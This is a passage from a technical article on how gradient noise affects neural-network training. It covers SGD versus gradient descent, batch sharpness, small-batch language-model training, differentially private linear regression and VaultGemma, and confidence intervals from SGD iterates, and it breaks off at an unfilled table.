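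These runs still used random crops and flips of the images, which add noise. To remove this noise, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of every image in advance and kept them fixed. Penalised GD then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. With no altered images at all, GD reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after retuning, so which method appears better depends on the SGD settings.

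Reshuffling the batches also made little difference. When SGD used the same batches in the same order on every pass, its accuracy fell only to 95.25%. Geiping and colleagues traced most of this drop to batch normalisation, a network component that rescales activity using the other images in the batch. With a different kind of normalisation, accuracy was 94.55% with reshuffling and 94.44% without it.

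Injecting simple noise into GD did not close the gap with SGD. Additive noise reduced GD's accuracy from 75% to 61%, and multiplicative noise raised it to 79%. Those runs used the short GD schedule, so they do not show what injected noise would do in longer training. The experiment shows that a network trained without batch noise can generalise as well as one trained with SGD. This does not rule out an effect of the noise, because the penalty that replaced it copies one of its effects.

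### How small batches limit sharpness

When GD trains a network with a constant step size, the largest eigenvalue of H usually rises until it reaches about 2/η, the stability limit on a quadratic, and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Under SGD the eigenvalue stops rising at a lower value, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η under SGD, and found one they call Batch Sharpness:

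E[gᵀH_B g] / E‖g‖²

Here g and H_B are the gradient and curvature matrix of the loss on a random batch B. The ratio is the average curvature that each batch's own loss has along its own gradient, with more weight on batches with long gradients. A step of −ηg changes the batch's loss by about

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2) gᵀH_B g

so an average step lowers the loss on the batch that produced it only if Batch Sharpness is below 2/η.

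The earlier example with losses ½θ² and (3/2)θ² shows how Batch Sharpness differs from ordinary sharpness. The full loss has curvature 2, but the steeper example has a longer gradient and so gets more weight. With one example per batch, the Batch Sharpness is (1 × 1 + 9 × 3)/(1 + 9) = 2.8. This equals 2/η at η = 0.71, whereas GD is stable up to η = 1. For a given step size, SGD therefore reaches its limit at a lower curvature of the full loss. The limit is approximate even in this example, since the expected squared parameter diverges only above η = 0.8. The evidence that networks settle near 2/η comes mainly from experiments.

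Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also used 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Batch Sharpness rose during training and then stayed near 2/η at every batch size and step size they tried. When they raised the step size or reduced the batch size partway through a run, the training loss spiked and Batch Sharpness settled at the new limit. The largest eigenvalue of H had been below both the old and new values of 2/η, so it could not have caused the instability by itself.

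They then compared SGD, using batches of 16, with GD plus several kinds of noise. Neither Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction nor noise with the diagonal of SGD's covariance limited the largest eigenvalue. They report that injected noise fails to do so even when its covariance matches that of SGD. Giving each training example a random Gaussian weight did limit the eigenvalue. Random weights change both the gradient and the curvature of the loss at each step, while injected noise changes only the gradient.

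These experiments measured curvature in networks trained by SGD without momentum, and Andreyev and Beneventano leave open how the effect influences performance. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that with a momentum of β, Batch Sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, these limits are 2 and 38, compared with 20 without momentum. Momentum therefore tends to lead training to flatter regions when batches are small and sharper ones when they are large, so comparing batch sizes at fixed momentum does not isolate the effect of the noise.

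### Noise that carries information about the data

Batch noise also differs from injected noise because it is larger where the training examples disagree. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* compares GD, SGD and GD with data-independent Gaussian noise, using the same starting points and settings. The test uses artificial losses with two parameters instead of a network. Each function in a population of 30 has a minimum at (7, 7) and one minimum or maximum elsewhere. Each training loss averages 30 functions drawn at random from this population, with replacement, so some of the other minima can become deep by chance.

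The average test loss over 100 starting points was about 14 for GD, 11 for GD with injected noise and 5 for SGD. In one training set, a misleading minimum was deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7). SGD still moved to (7, 7), where the gradients of the individual functions varied less, whereas a bias toward flat regions would have led it to the misleading minimum.

The design favours this mechanism because all the functions share the good minimum but differ at the others. Real data may not have this property. The paper's neural-network experiment, on pictures of clothing, added a penalty on batch gradients to SGD. A weak penalty consistently lowered the average test loss over three runs. This supports the penalty, but the experiment did not include GD and does not show how much SGD's own noise contributes.

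### Repeated and fresh data

In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023), Vyas, Morwani and colleagues tested whether the benefit of small batches depends on repeating data. They trained a small GPT-2 language model on web text, and image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they approximated fresh data with ten passes over randomly altered images. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates and averaged the results of at least four runs.

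With repeated data, the large-batch runs were ahead at first but levelled off at a worse test loss, and the small-batch runs overtook them. With fresh data, the large-batch runs stayed ahead. This does not mean that large batches use data more efficiently, because a larger batch of fresh data contains more information as well as less noise. But if noise led to better solutions, the small-batch runs should eventually have overtaken the large-batch runs, as they did with repeated data.

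In a second experiment, Vyas and colleagues tested whether noise had led training along a different path by increasing the batch size partway through runs on fresh data. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, although for GPT-2 the curve was shifted in time. They concluded that SGD follows roughly the same path as GD, with noise around it. The quadratic theory predicts this for the mean of the parameters, but it is not guaranteed for a neural network. They also found that weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters at each step, can still improve results on fresh data.

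Later theory agrees in a simple case. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that start with small weights and learn a linear map from fresh examples. GD learns the map's components from largest to smallest. SGD learns them in the same order but takes longer on each one. The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, but experiments without those assumptions showed the same pattern.

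### Small batches in language models

Several newer experiments found that small batches work very well for language models, even when most of the text has not already appeared in training. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, with batches of 1 to 4,096 text sequences. They tuned SGD and three other optimisers separately at each batch size, and all four did best with the smallest batches. But every run used the same amount of text, so a batch size of 1 allowed 4,096 times as many updates as the largest batch. Marek and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller steps, which do not require the optimiser to predict the loss far from the current parameters.

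Their results also explain why some earlier studies found small batches to be worse. Most language models use Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. A setting called β₂ controls how slowly old gradients lose weight in the second average. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight halves after about 13.5 updates. That covers about 6,900 sequences when the batch size is 512, but fewer than 14 when it is 1. Raising β₂ to 0.9999 at a batch size of 1 brings the half-life back to about 6,900 sequences. Marek and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. Adjusting β₂ in this way removed the difference.

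Tuning also affected their larger runs. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD without momentum at batch size 1 matched a standard Adam baseline at batch size 512, and Adam at batch size 1 beat it. But the baseline used default settings, because tuning it would have taken too much compute. On a model with 124 million parameters, where Marek and colleagues tuned every method's step size, Adam at batch size 1 only matched the baseline and SGD did slightly worse.

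Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) separated the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates in *Is your batch size the problem?* With a fixed amount of text, SGD with momentum matched Adam at small batch sizes and fell behind at large ones. When they trained with large batches for more updates, the gap shrank, and with long enough training SGD could match or beat Adam. On a model with a billion parameters, SGD finished ahead of Adam after 850,000 updates with batches of 16. SGD's poor results with large batches therefore came largely from too few updates, and do not show that it needs noise.

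Adam can make better use of large batches because noise slows it down. Consider a simplified version that moves each parameter by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient. If the exact gradient is g and the noise from one example is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average sign over batches of size B is

erf(√(B/2) g/σ)

where erf is the error function, which is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1. For g/σ = 0.01, the average sign is 0.008 with one example and 0.08 with 100. The larger batch makes the parameter move ten times as fast on average, while SGD's average step stays the same. Noise therefore changes the mean path of this method even on a quadratic, where it leaves the mean path of SGD unchanged.

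### Batch size changes which optimiser is best

Dang and colleagues compared five optimisers on 1.7 billion tokens of text, tuning each one at every batch size. SOAP, a relative of Adam that also accounts for relationships between parameters, had the lowest validation loss for batches of 128,000 to one million tokens. At two million tokens it came third, behind a related method called Shampoo. The differences in loss were small, at most about 0.02 natural-log units.

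A quadratic example shows how such reversals can happen. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature, which speeds up learning in flat directions but also amplifies their noise. In the earlier example with H = diag(1, 0.1), η = 0.1 and noise of variance 1, it cuts the error in the flat direction tenfold in 22 steps, compared with 229 for SGD, but raises the long-run variance there from 0.50 to 5.26. With a batch 100 times as large, Newton's method would have a variance of only 0.053 in that direction, so its extra speed would add little error. Dang and colleagues prove that SGD can be better at small batch sizes and Newton's method at large ones, even when each uses its best step size and momentum.

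They also tested which directions contribute to the higher loss when the batch size grows. Partway through training a language model, they increased the batch size 16-fold and multiplied the step size by four, which raised the loss compared with a run that kept the small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. The likely cause is that a single step-size rule suits most directions but not the sharpest ones. Small batches were better here because of how they updated those directions, which is different from noise leading the model to a better solution. The comparison covers only the period soon after the switch, not the final loss.

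### Batch noise and Adam's preference for flat regions

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, studied a way in which noise could still regularise Adam. They measure sharpness by how much the loss can rise when every parameter moves by up to a small fixed amount. For small movements, this is proportional to the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With full batches, Adam's memory of past gradients penalises this sum with a strength proportional to

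β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

For the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the value is 9 − 999 = −990. Because this penalty is negative, Adam is biased towards sharper regions. If both settings are 0.9, the bias disappears.

Batch noise adds a term that can counteract this, and its size depends on the ratio of the noise scale to the batch size. The noise scale is the trace of the single-example gradient covariance divided by the squared length of the full gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise and the exact gradient have the same average squared length. For β₁ = 0.9, the theory predicts that raising β₂ favours sharper regions when batches are much larger than twice the noise scale, and flatter regions when they are much smaller than that. The derivation drops higher-order noise terms and replaces each parameter's noise ratio with a single average, so it predicts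 the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

To test this with repeated data, Cattaneo and Shigida trained a small language model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. They recorded the best validation result in each run, which removes the effect of stopping time. A larger β₂ mostly improved that result with small batches and worsened it with large ones. These runs show that noise changes the best setting for Adam, and that the common choice of a large β₂ can improve generalisation when batches are small. The experiment did not compare a noisy run with an equally well-tuned noiseless one.

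The effect of β₂ on sharpness also reversed in a 280-million-parameter model trained for one pass over about 25 billion tokens. Overfitting was not a concern in that run, so any benefit of flatter regions would have to appear after pretraining. Other researchers have linked greater sharpness after pretraining to a larger drop in performance from storing the parameters at lower precision, and to more forgetting from training on new tasks. Cattaneo and Shigida did not test whether small batches reduced either problem.

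## Calculating the accuracy cost of noise added for privacy

Batch noise disappears when every step uses the whole dataset, but private training always needs some noise, because the privacy guarantee depends on it. For linear regression, we can calculate how far this noise moves the parameters, and the distance is small when the dataset is large enough. Privately trained language models have lost much more accuracy, especially on factual questions.

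### Differential privacy

A trained model can reveal whether a particular record was in its training data, and sometimes it reproduces the record. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result. A randomised training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set R of possible results,

P(result from D is in R) ≤ e^ε P(result from D′ is in R) + δ

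Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome with a 1% probability without someone's record has at most about a 2.7% probability with it. Ordinary GD cannot meet this condition because changing one example can change its result with certainty.

Private GD first shortens every example's gradient that is longer than a threshold γ to length γ, which is known as clipping. It then averages the gradients over all n examples and adds Gaussian noise of variance λ² to each coordinate. Replacing one example moves the average by at most 2γ/n, and the noise has to hide this change. Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, measure privacy with a budget ρ, which is also smaller for stronger guarantees. Each step uses up (2γ/n)²/(2λ²) of the budget, and the costs of T steps add up, so the noise variance must be

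λ² = 2Tγ²/(ρn²)

Longer training requires more noise at every step. A budget of ρ = 0.1 guarantees an ε of about 2.45 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

### The error in linear regression

As long as no gradient is longer than γ, clipping changes nothing and the method is GD with additive noise on a quadratic. By the earlier recursion, the parameters then have a Gaussian distribution around θ̂, apart from an exponentially decaying term left over from the starting point. With H = I and η = ¼, their variance settles at λ²/7 per coordinate. Suppose there are p parameters, the label errors have variance σ², and the threshold is γ = cσ√p for some constant c. The noise then adds

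pλ²/7 = (2c²T/7) σ²p²/(ρn²)

to the expected squared distance from θ̂. One factor of p counts the coordinates. The other comes from the threshold, because an input with p standard Gaussian entries has length of about √p, which makes its gradient about √p times the prediction error.

Brown and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the distance to the target parameters is at most

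√(σ²p/n) + σp/(√ρ n)

The first term is the sampling error, the distance between θ̂ and θ⋆. The second is the error added by the privacy noise, and it equals the first multiplied by √(p/(nρ)). For p = 100, n = 100,000 and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 0.1. Since the privacy noise is independent of the data, the squared distances add, so the noise would raise the expected squared distance by only 1%.

The constants that the bound omits can change this conclusion. The table gives the expected squared distance from θ̂ for the same p, n and ρ, with σ = 1 and a starting distance of 1. The threshold γ is 5√p, as in most of the experiments by Brown and colleagues.

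| Steps T | Left over from the start | Privacy noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0563 | 0.0003 | 0.0566 |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.0007 | 0.0039 |
| 16 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

The squared sampling error is 0.001, so even with the best number of steps, privacy noise adds slightly more error than sampling does. The bound is more useful for predicting the effect of extra data. With ten times as many examples, the squared privacy noise falls a hundredfold and the squared sampling error only tenfold. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, sampling error dominated once the dataset was large enough.

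The hardest part of the proof is showing that a threshold of order √p is high enough to avoid clipping. A worst-case bound on the gradient's length is of order p, and a threshold that high would raise the privacy error to order p^(3/2)/n. Brown and colleagues show that the noise in the parameters is rarely aligned with any particular input, so the prediction errors stay small throughout training. For p = 10,000, the lower threshold reduces the number of examples needed from about a million to about 10,000, ignoring constants and the privacy budget.

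The theorem assumes standard Gaussian inputs, and its proof requires the curvatures to be similar in all directions. In a direction of curvature 0.01, the same noise would eventually produce a variance 88 times as large as in a direction of curvature 1. Learning that direction would also take more steps, which would require more noise at each step.

### Other private methods

AdaSSP, a popular alternative to private gradient descent (GD), adds noise only once, to the matrix XᵀX and the vector Xᵀy, and then solves a ridge regression. When Brown and colleagues kept n at 100 times p and increased both, the error of private GD stayed constant while that of AdaSSP grew like √p.

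Aryanfard, Henzinger and Rostamkhani (2026), in *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression*, found a counterexample to AdaSSP's published error bound and proved a corrected bound for a slightly modified version of the algorithm. For inputs and labels of bounded size, the excess training loss, summed over examples, is at most of order √p/ε, even if the loss is almost flat in some directions. A second bound is tighter when the loss has enough curvature in every direction. For inputs of length √p, this second bound corresponds to a distance from θ̂ of order p^(3/2)/(nε), which is consistent with the simulations.

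Aryanfard and colleagues prove that some of this cost is unavoidable. If each parameter must lie in a fixed interval and ε = 1, every private method has an excess summed loss of at least order √p, up to logarithmic factors, on some large datasets. They also extend AdaSSP to data that arrive one example at a time, with a new private estimate after each. On three real datasets, a version with a smaller, heuristically chosen penalty reduced error by a factor of 2.45 to more than 50 compared with the best competing private method.

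All these rates say little when there are about as many parameters as examples. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, point out that existing bounds then guarantee no more than one could get by setting every parameter to zero. They calculate the exact error for several methods, including one that adds a single random linear term, of strength ν, to the summed loss. For squared error with a vanishing ridge penalty and a ratio r = p/n below 1, the squared H-norm distance from θ⋆ approaches

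σ²r/(1 − r) + ν²r²/(1 − r)³

At r = 0.1, the factors multiplying σ² and ν² are 0.11 and 0.014. At r = 0.9, they are 9 and 810. If there are more parameters than examples, the error without privacy is finite, but any positive ν makes it infinite, because the random term decreases without bound along directions in which the loss is flat. A ridge penalty prevents this. The underlying theorem requires such a penalty and a loss that limits large residuals, so the formula describes a limiting case.

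### How clipping biases the solution

Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for everyone, and 90 of 100 people have the label 0 while the other ten have the label 10. The training minimiser is the average, 1. With a clipping threshold of γ = 1, each label of 10 contributes a gradient of size 1 instead of about 9. The clipped gradients balance when 0.9θ = 0.1, so training settles around θ = 0.11.

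Raising the threshold reduces this bias but requires more noise. The table uses η = ¼, T = 20 and ρ = 0.1. In the last column, the dataset has ten times as many people with each label.

| Threshold γ | Average θ | Squared bias | Privacy variance, n = 100 | Squared distance from 1, n = 100 | Squared distance from 1, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.790 | 0.006 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
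| 6 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.225 | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.006 |

With 100 people, the middle threshold is best even though it clips the gradients of everyone with the label 10. With 1,000 people, it is about 20 times worse than no clipping. Bias and noise therefore need separate calculations. More data reduces the noise at a fixed threshold, and averaging the iterates can too, but neither removes the bias.

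In linear regression, clipping is equivalent to replacing the squared error with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for residuals up to γ/‖xᵢ‖ in size and linear beyond that. The parameters then scatter around the minimiser of this loss instead of θ̂. If the label errors are symmetric and independent of the inputs, the large errors on each side cancel and clipping causes little bias. In the example with 100 parameters, lowering the threshold from 5√p to 2√p would cut the squared noise by 84% and clip only about 5% of gradients near the solution. Simulations by Brown and colleagues showed that the lowest error can occur with substantial clipping.

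Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting to Noise Tails in Private Linear Regression*, work out how to choose the threshold when label errors may be skewed or occasionally very large. They run noisy clipped gradient descent on a Huber loss and assume only that the errors have mean zero and bounded variance at every input. Raising the threshold reduces the bias but increases both the privacy noise and the influence of extreme labels. The right threshold therefore depends on the sample size, the privacy parameters and how common extreme errors are.

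### Confidence intervals for the training minimiser

The spread of the private parameters can also show how much the noise has affected them. Brown and colleagues collect m estimates of a parameter and report their mean plus or minus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the estimates and t comes from Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval from ten estimates, t is 2.26. The estimates can be the endpoints of separate runs, widely spaced checkpoints from one run, or averages over successive blocks of one run. The calculation uses only parameters that are already private, so it causes no further privacy loss, although one privacy budget must cover all the training steps.

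Brown and colleagues prove that the first two methods reach nearly the stated coverage when no clipping occurs and the runs or gaps are long enough. In their simulations, all three methods produced valid intervals. But separate runs gave wide intervals when the total number of steps was small, because every run had to move away from the starting point again. The checkpoint method left out most of the iterates, and block averages were reliable only if the blocks were long.

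These intervals are for θ̂, or for the minimiser of the clipped loss if clipping occurs. They leave out the sampling error between θ̂ and θ⋆. If the privacy and sampling variances are equal, a 95% interval for θ̂ contains θ⋆ only about 83% of the time. If the privacy variance is a tenth of the sampling variance, the figure falls to about 45%. Reading the interval as one for θ⋆ is therefore more misleading when privacy requires less noise.

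### Does privacy noise regularise?

In linear regression without clipping, privacy noise has mean zero, so it cannot reduce the expected squared distance to any fixed target. Clipping can reduce this distance by limiting the influence of unusual labels. In neural networks, the noise itself might also help.

In *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) trained an image classifier with 25 million parameters on ImageNet for 72,000 steps at several batch sizes, adding Gaussian noise of the same size to every average gradient. Small batches gave better accuracy than large ones. Earlier work had found the same with gradient clipping, but these runs did not use it, so clipping cannot be the only cause. Small batches kept their advantage even though, at a batch size of 128, the added noise had a larger norm than the gradient throughout training.

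This is a problem for private training, which needs large batches to dilute the noise. The comparison varied the batch size and kept the added noise the same, so it doesn't show that the added noise itself helps. All the runs also used a step size of 0.5, which may explain some of the gap if it suited small batches better.

Sander and colleagues found a possible benefit of added noise in sparse regression with squared parameters, where smaller starting values lead to sparser solutions. Let A be the training loss summed over the run and hⱼ the mean square of input j. In a continuous approximation, batch noise has the same effect as multiplying the starting size for coefficient j by exp(−2ηhⱼA), and added noise of relative size s multiplies it again by exp(−2ηs²A). If ηA = 1, hⱼ = 1 and s = 0.5, batch noise reduces the effective starting size to 13.5% of its original value, and the added noise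 reduces it to 8.2%.

The added noise also moves the coefficients in directions that ordinary SGD never does. Training then ends at a different exact fit, as if it had started from other coefficients, and the possible gap between the two fits grows with s. In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero, the smaller effective start affected the result more than this shift did. SGD ended closer to the true coefficients than GD, and SGD with added noise ended closest.

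However, the added noise in this model shrinks to zero along with the training loss. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that such noise would give no meaningful privacy guarantee, and that constant-size noise would stop the model from converging. The sparse regression result therefore does not show that private training gains the same benefit.

### Privately trained language models

VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, is the largest openly released model that Google trained privately from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report training it for 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The privacy guarantee for any single sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.614γ to each coordinate of the summed gradient.

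Over a billion coordinates, this gives the average gradient a noise vector about 0.037γ long. Batch sampling contributes at most γ/√518,000, or 0.0014γ, so the privacy noise was at least 27 times as large. In *VaultGemma*, the announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) use this dominance to simplify their predictions of training loss. They find that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. The noise calculation suggests why, since the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters and is inversely proportional to the batch size.

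The table gives accuracies in per cent from the technical report. The model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, lists the same scores for VaultGemma.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
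| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

VaultGemma performs roughly like GPT-2, a model from 2019, and trails Gemma 3 most on factual questions. Part of that gap exists because VaultGemma uses the data and much of the design of the older Gemma 2 series, not because of privacy.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write encyclopedia articles and used an automated check to find the percentage of claims that the real article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

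Adding privacy only during fine-tuning reduced accuracy less. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on articles that included AI topics too recent for its original training data. On those topics, the model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at the stricter setting the model gained nothing measurable from the new articles. Private fine-tuning also spread the model's predictions over more possible next words, which may make false statements more likely.

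In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues separated the effect of noise from that of clipping. They taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data, always with the same clipping threshold. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise for ε = 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. Since the clipping threshold was the same, the noise must have prevented the learning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) similarly compares clipping alone with clipping plus noise at ε = 5 to study memorisation in four models, including VaultGemma.

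Repetition also weakens the protection, because VaultGemma's guarantee treats every copy of a text as a separate example. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues detected no memorisation in about a million samples of the training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi's *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* instead tested passages that appear at least five times in a public text collection. Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

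## Error bars from the noise in training

An expected squared distance is an average over many possible training runs, but a trainer usually has only one trained model. To put error bars on that model, we need to know how often a run ends much farther from the optimum than average.

### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a large squared distance using only its mean. A nonnegative quantity is at least k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the squared distance is ten or more times its expected value in at most 10% of runs.

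This bound is weak because it must hold for every distribution, including one in which the squared distance is zero in 90% of runs and ten times the mean in the rest. Training noise rarely produces such a distribution. If a single parameter has a Gaussian error with mean zero, its squared error exceeds ten times the mean in only 0.16% of runs. The limit that covers 95% of runs is 20 times the mean by Markov's inequality, but 3.84 times the mean for the Gaussian error. With 100 independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, it falls to 1.24 times the mean.

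### The Gaussian limit for averaged iterates

Averaging the iterates allows a much sharper statement. On a quadratic, the error of the average is −H⁻¹ times the average of n gradient noises, plus a term from the starting point that shrinks faster. The central limit theorem makes an average of many such noises approximately Gaussian if their variance is finite. For large n, the error θ̄ − θ⋆ of the averaged iterate θ̄ is therefore approximately Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

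H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n

where H and S are the curvature matrix and the gradient-noise covariance at θ⋆. Singh and Shukla (2026), in *Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the version that Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992. It covers strongly convex losses and step sizes that shrink like t^(−a), with a between ½ and 1.

Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the variance of one parameter. For a linear model, the prediction xᵀθ̄ has variance xᵀH⁻¹SH⁻¹x/n. Flat directions are the most uncertain. If H = diag(1, 0.1) and the noise has variance 1 in both coordinates, the error bar is ten times as wide in the flat direction as in the steep one.

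The interval estimates θ⋆ only if every training step uses a new example. If training reuses a fixed dataset, the interval estimates θ̂ instead, so longer training narrows it without moving it closer to θ⋆.

The Gaussian approximation can improve slowly as the number of steps grows. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sheshukova, Samsonov and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the probability that the approximation assigns to any convex region. With step sizes that shrink like t^(−3/4), the bound after n steps is of order n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this is 0.1 for 10,000 steps and 0.03 for a million.

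### Estimating the covariance

The plug-in method estimates H by averaging the second derivatives of each example's loss along the run. It estimates S by averaging ggᵀ, where g is the gradient used at each step. This works because the exact gradient is close to zero near the solution, so g is almost entirely noise. But second derivatives are often unavailable, and inverting the estimate of H takes on the order of d³ operations for d parameters.

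Another approach uses only the iterates. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent Through Bias Reduction*, point out that treating them as n independent measurements greatly underestimates the variance, because successive iterates are so similar. On a quadratic with constant steps and ηh = 0.1, the true variance of the average is 19 times the estimate that assumes independence. A nominal 95% interval based on that estimate would contain the optimum in only about 35% of runs.

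Batch means reduce this problem. The trainer averages the iterates in each of m consecutive blocks and applies the formula that Brown and colleagues use for privately trained parameters:

θ̄ ± t·s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the block averages, and t has m − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example with ηh = 0.1, using blocks of 10 iterates underestimates the variance by about 62%, because the block averages are still correlated. Using blocks of 100 underestimates it by about 9%.

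Singh and Shukla prove that, for long runs, this interval is valid for each parameter with as few as two blocks. Two blocks give a very wide interval, though, since t is 12.7 for 95% confidence, compared with 2.26 for ten blocks. An earlier method for all parameters jointly had to invert a matrix, which required more blocks than parameters. Singh and Shukla use only each parameter's own variance and widen all the intervals by a common factor. Without this adjustment, about five of every hundred 95% intervals would miss the true value on average.

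Wei and colleagues estimate the full covariance matrix from the iterates. The variance of an average depends on the covariances between all pairs of iterates, so their method multiplies each iterate's deviation by the sum of recent deviations, taken over a window slightly longer than the correlations last. With steps that shrink like t^(−a), its error is of order n^(−(1−a)/2), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with n^(−(1−a)/4) for earlier methods that use only the iterates.

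A trainer can also repeat the whole run and measure the spread of the results, but a confidence interval for θ⋆ requires separate data for each run. The multiplier bootstrap, which Sheshukova and colleagues analyse, instead reruns SGD on the same examples and multiplies each gradient by a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1. The spread of these perturbed averages around the original average approximates the spread of the original average around θ⋆. This approximation can be more accurate than the Gaussian limit, but every perturbed run requires a new set of gradients.

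### A numerical interval

Suppose a model has one parameter, the averaged iterate after 10,000 steps is 1.50, and the plug-in estimates are H = 2 and S = 8. The estimated variance is 8/(2² × 10,000) = 0.0002, so the standard error is 0.014.

Suppose also that the averages of five blocks of 2,000 steps are 1.46, 1.53, 1.49, 1.55 and 1.47. Their standard deviation is 0.039, and t is 2.78 for four degrees of freedom. The methods give these 95% intervals:

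| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, plug-in variance | 1.472 to 1.528 |
| Batch means, five blocks | 1.452 to 1.548 |
| Markov's inequality, plug-in variance | 1.437 to 1.563 |

The batch-means interval is wider than the first mainly because five numbers give only a rough estimate of the variance. Markov's interval is more than twice as wide as the Gaussian one, even though both use the same variance.

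### The shift and the starting point with constant steps

The 1992 theorem lets the step size shrink during training. Keslin and Wu study runs in which the step size is constant within each run and smaller for longer runs. They approximate the whole path of accumulated errors by a Gaussian process and bound the largest gap between the two over the run. They can then calculate the probability that the path ever crosses a given limit. In a simulated investment problem where SGD chooses the holdings, the probability of bankruptcy during a run of 4,096 steps was 23.97% in direct simulation and 23.98% under the approximation. Because the bound covers the whole path, it also gives intervals that remain valid when the trainer chooses the stopping point after seeing the run.

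But the average of the iterates may not be centred on the optimum. If η√n approaches a constant c, then √n times the error of the average is approximately Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹SH⁻¹ and mean

c·v + (1/c) ∫₀^∞ x(s) ds

Here ηv is the shift in the long-run mean caused by varying curvature, and x(s) is the error at time s of noiseless gradient flow from the same start. The first term grows with c because larger steps cause a larger shift, while the second shrinks because larger steps reduce the effect of the starting point sooner. Generally, no step size removes both terms.

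The loss e^θ − θ with gradient noise of variance 1 shows how much this matters. It is strongly convex only near its minimum at 0, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions. Both effects move the average to the left, and the table gives their sizes in standard errors for n = 10,000 and a start at θ = −1.

| Step size | Shift | Starting point | Total | Actual coverage of a 95% interval |
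|---|---|---|---|---|
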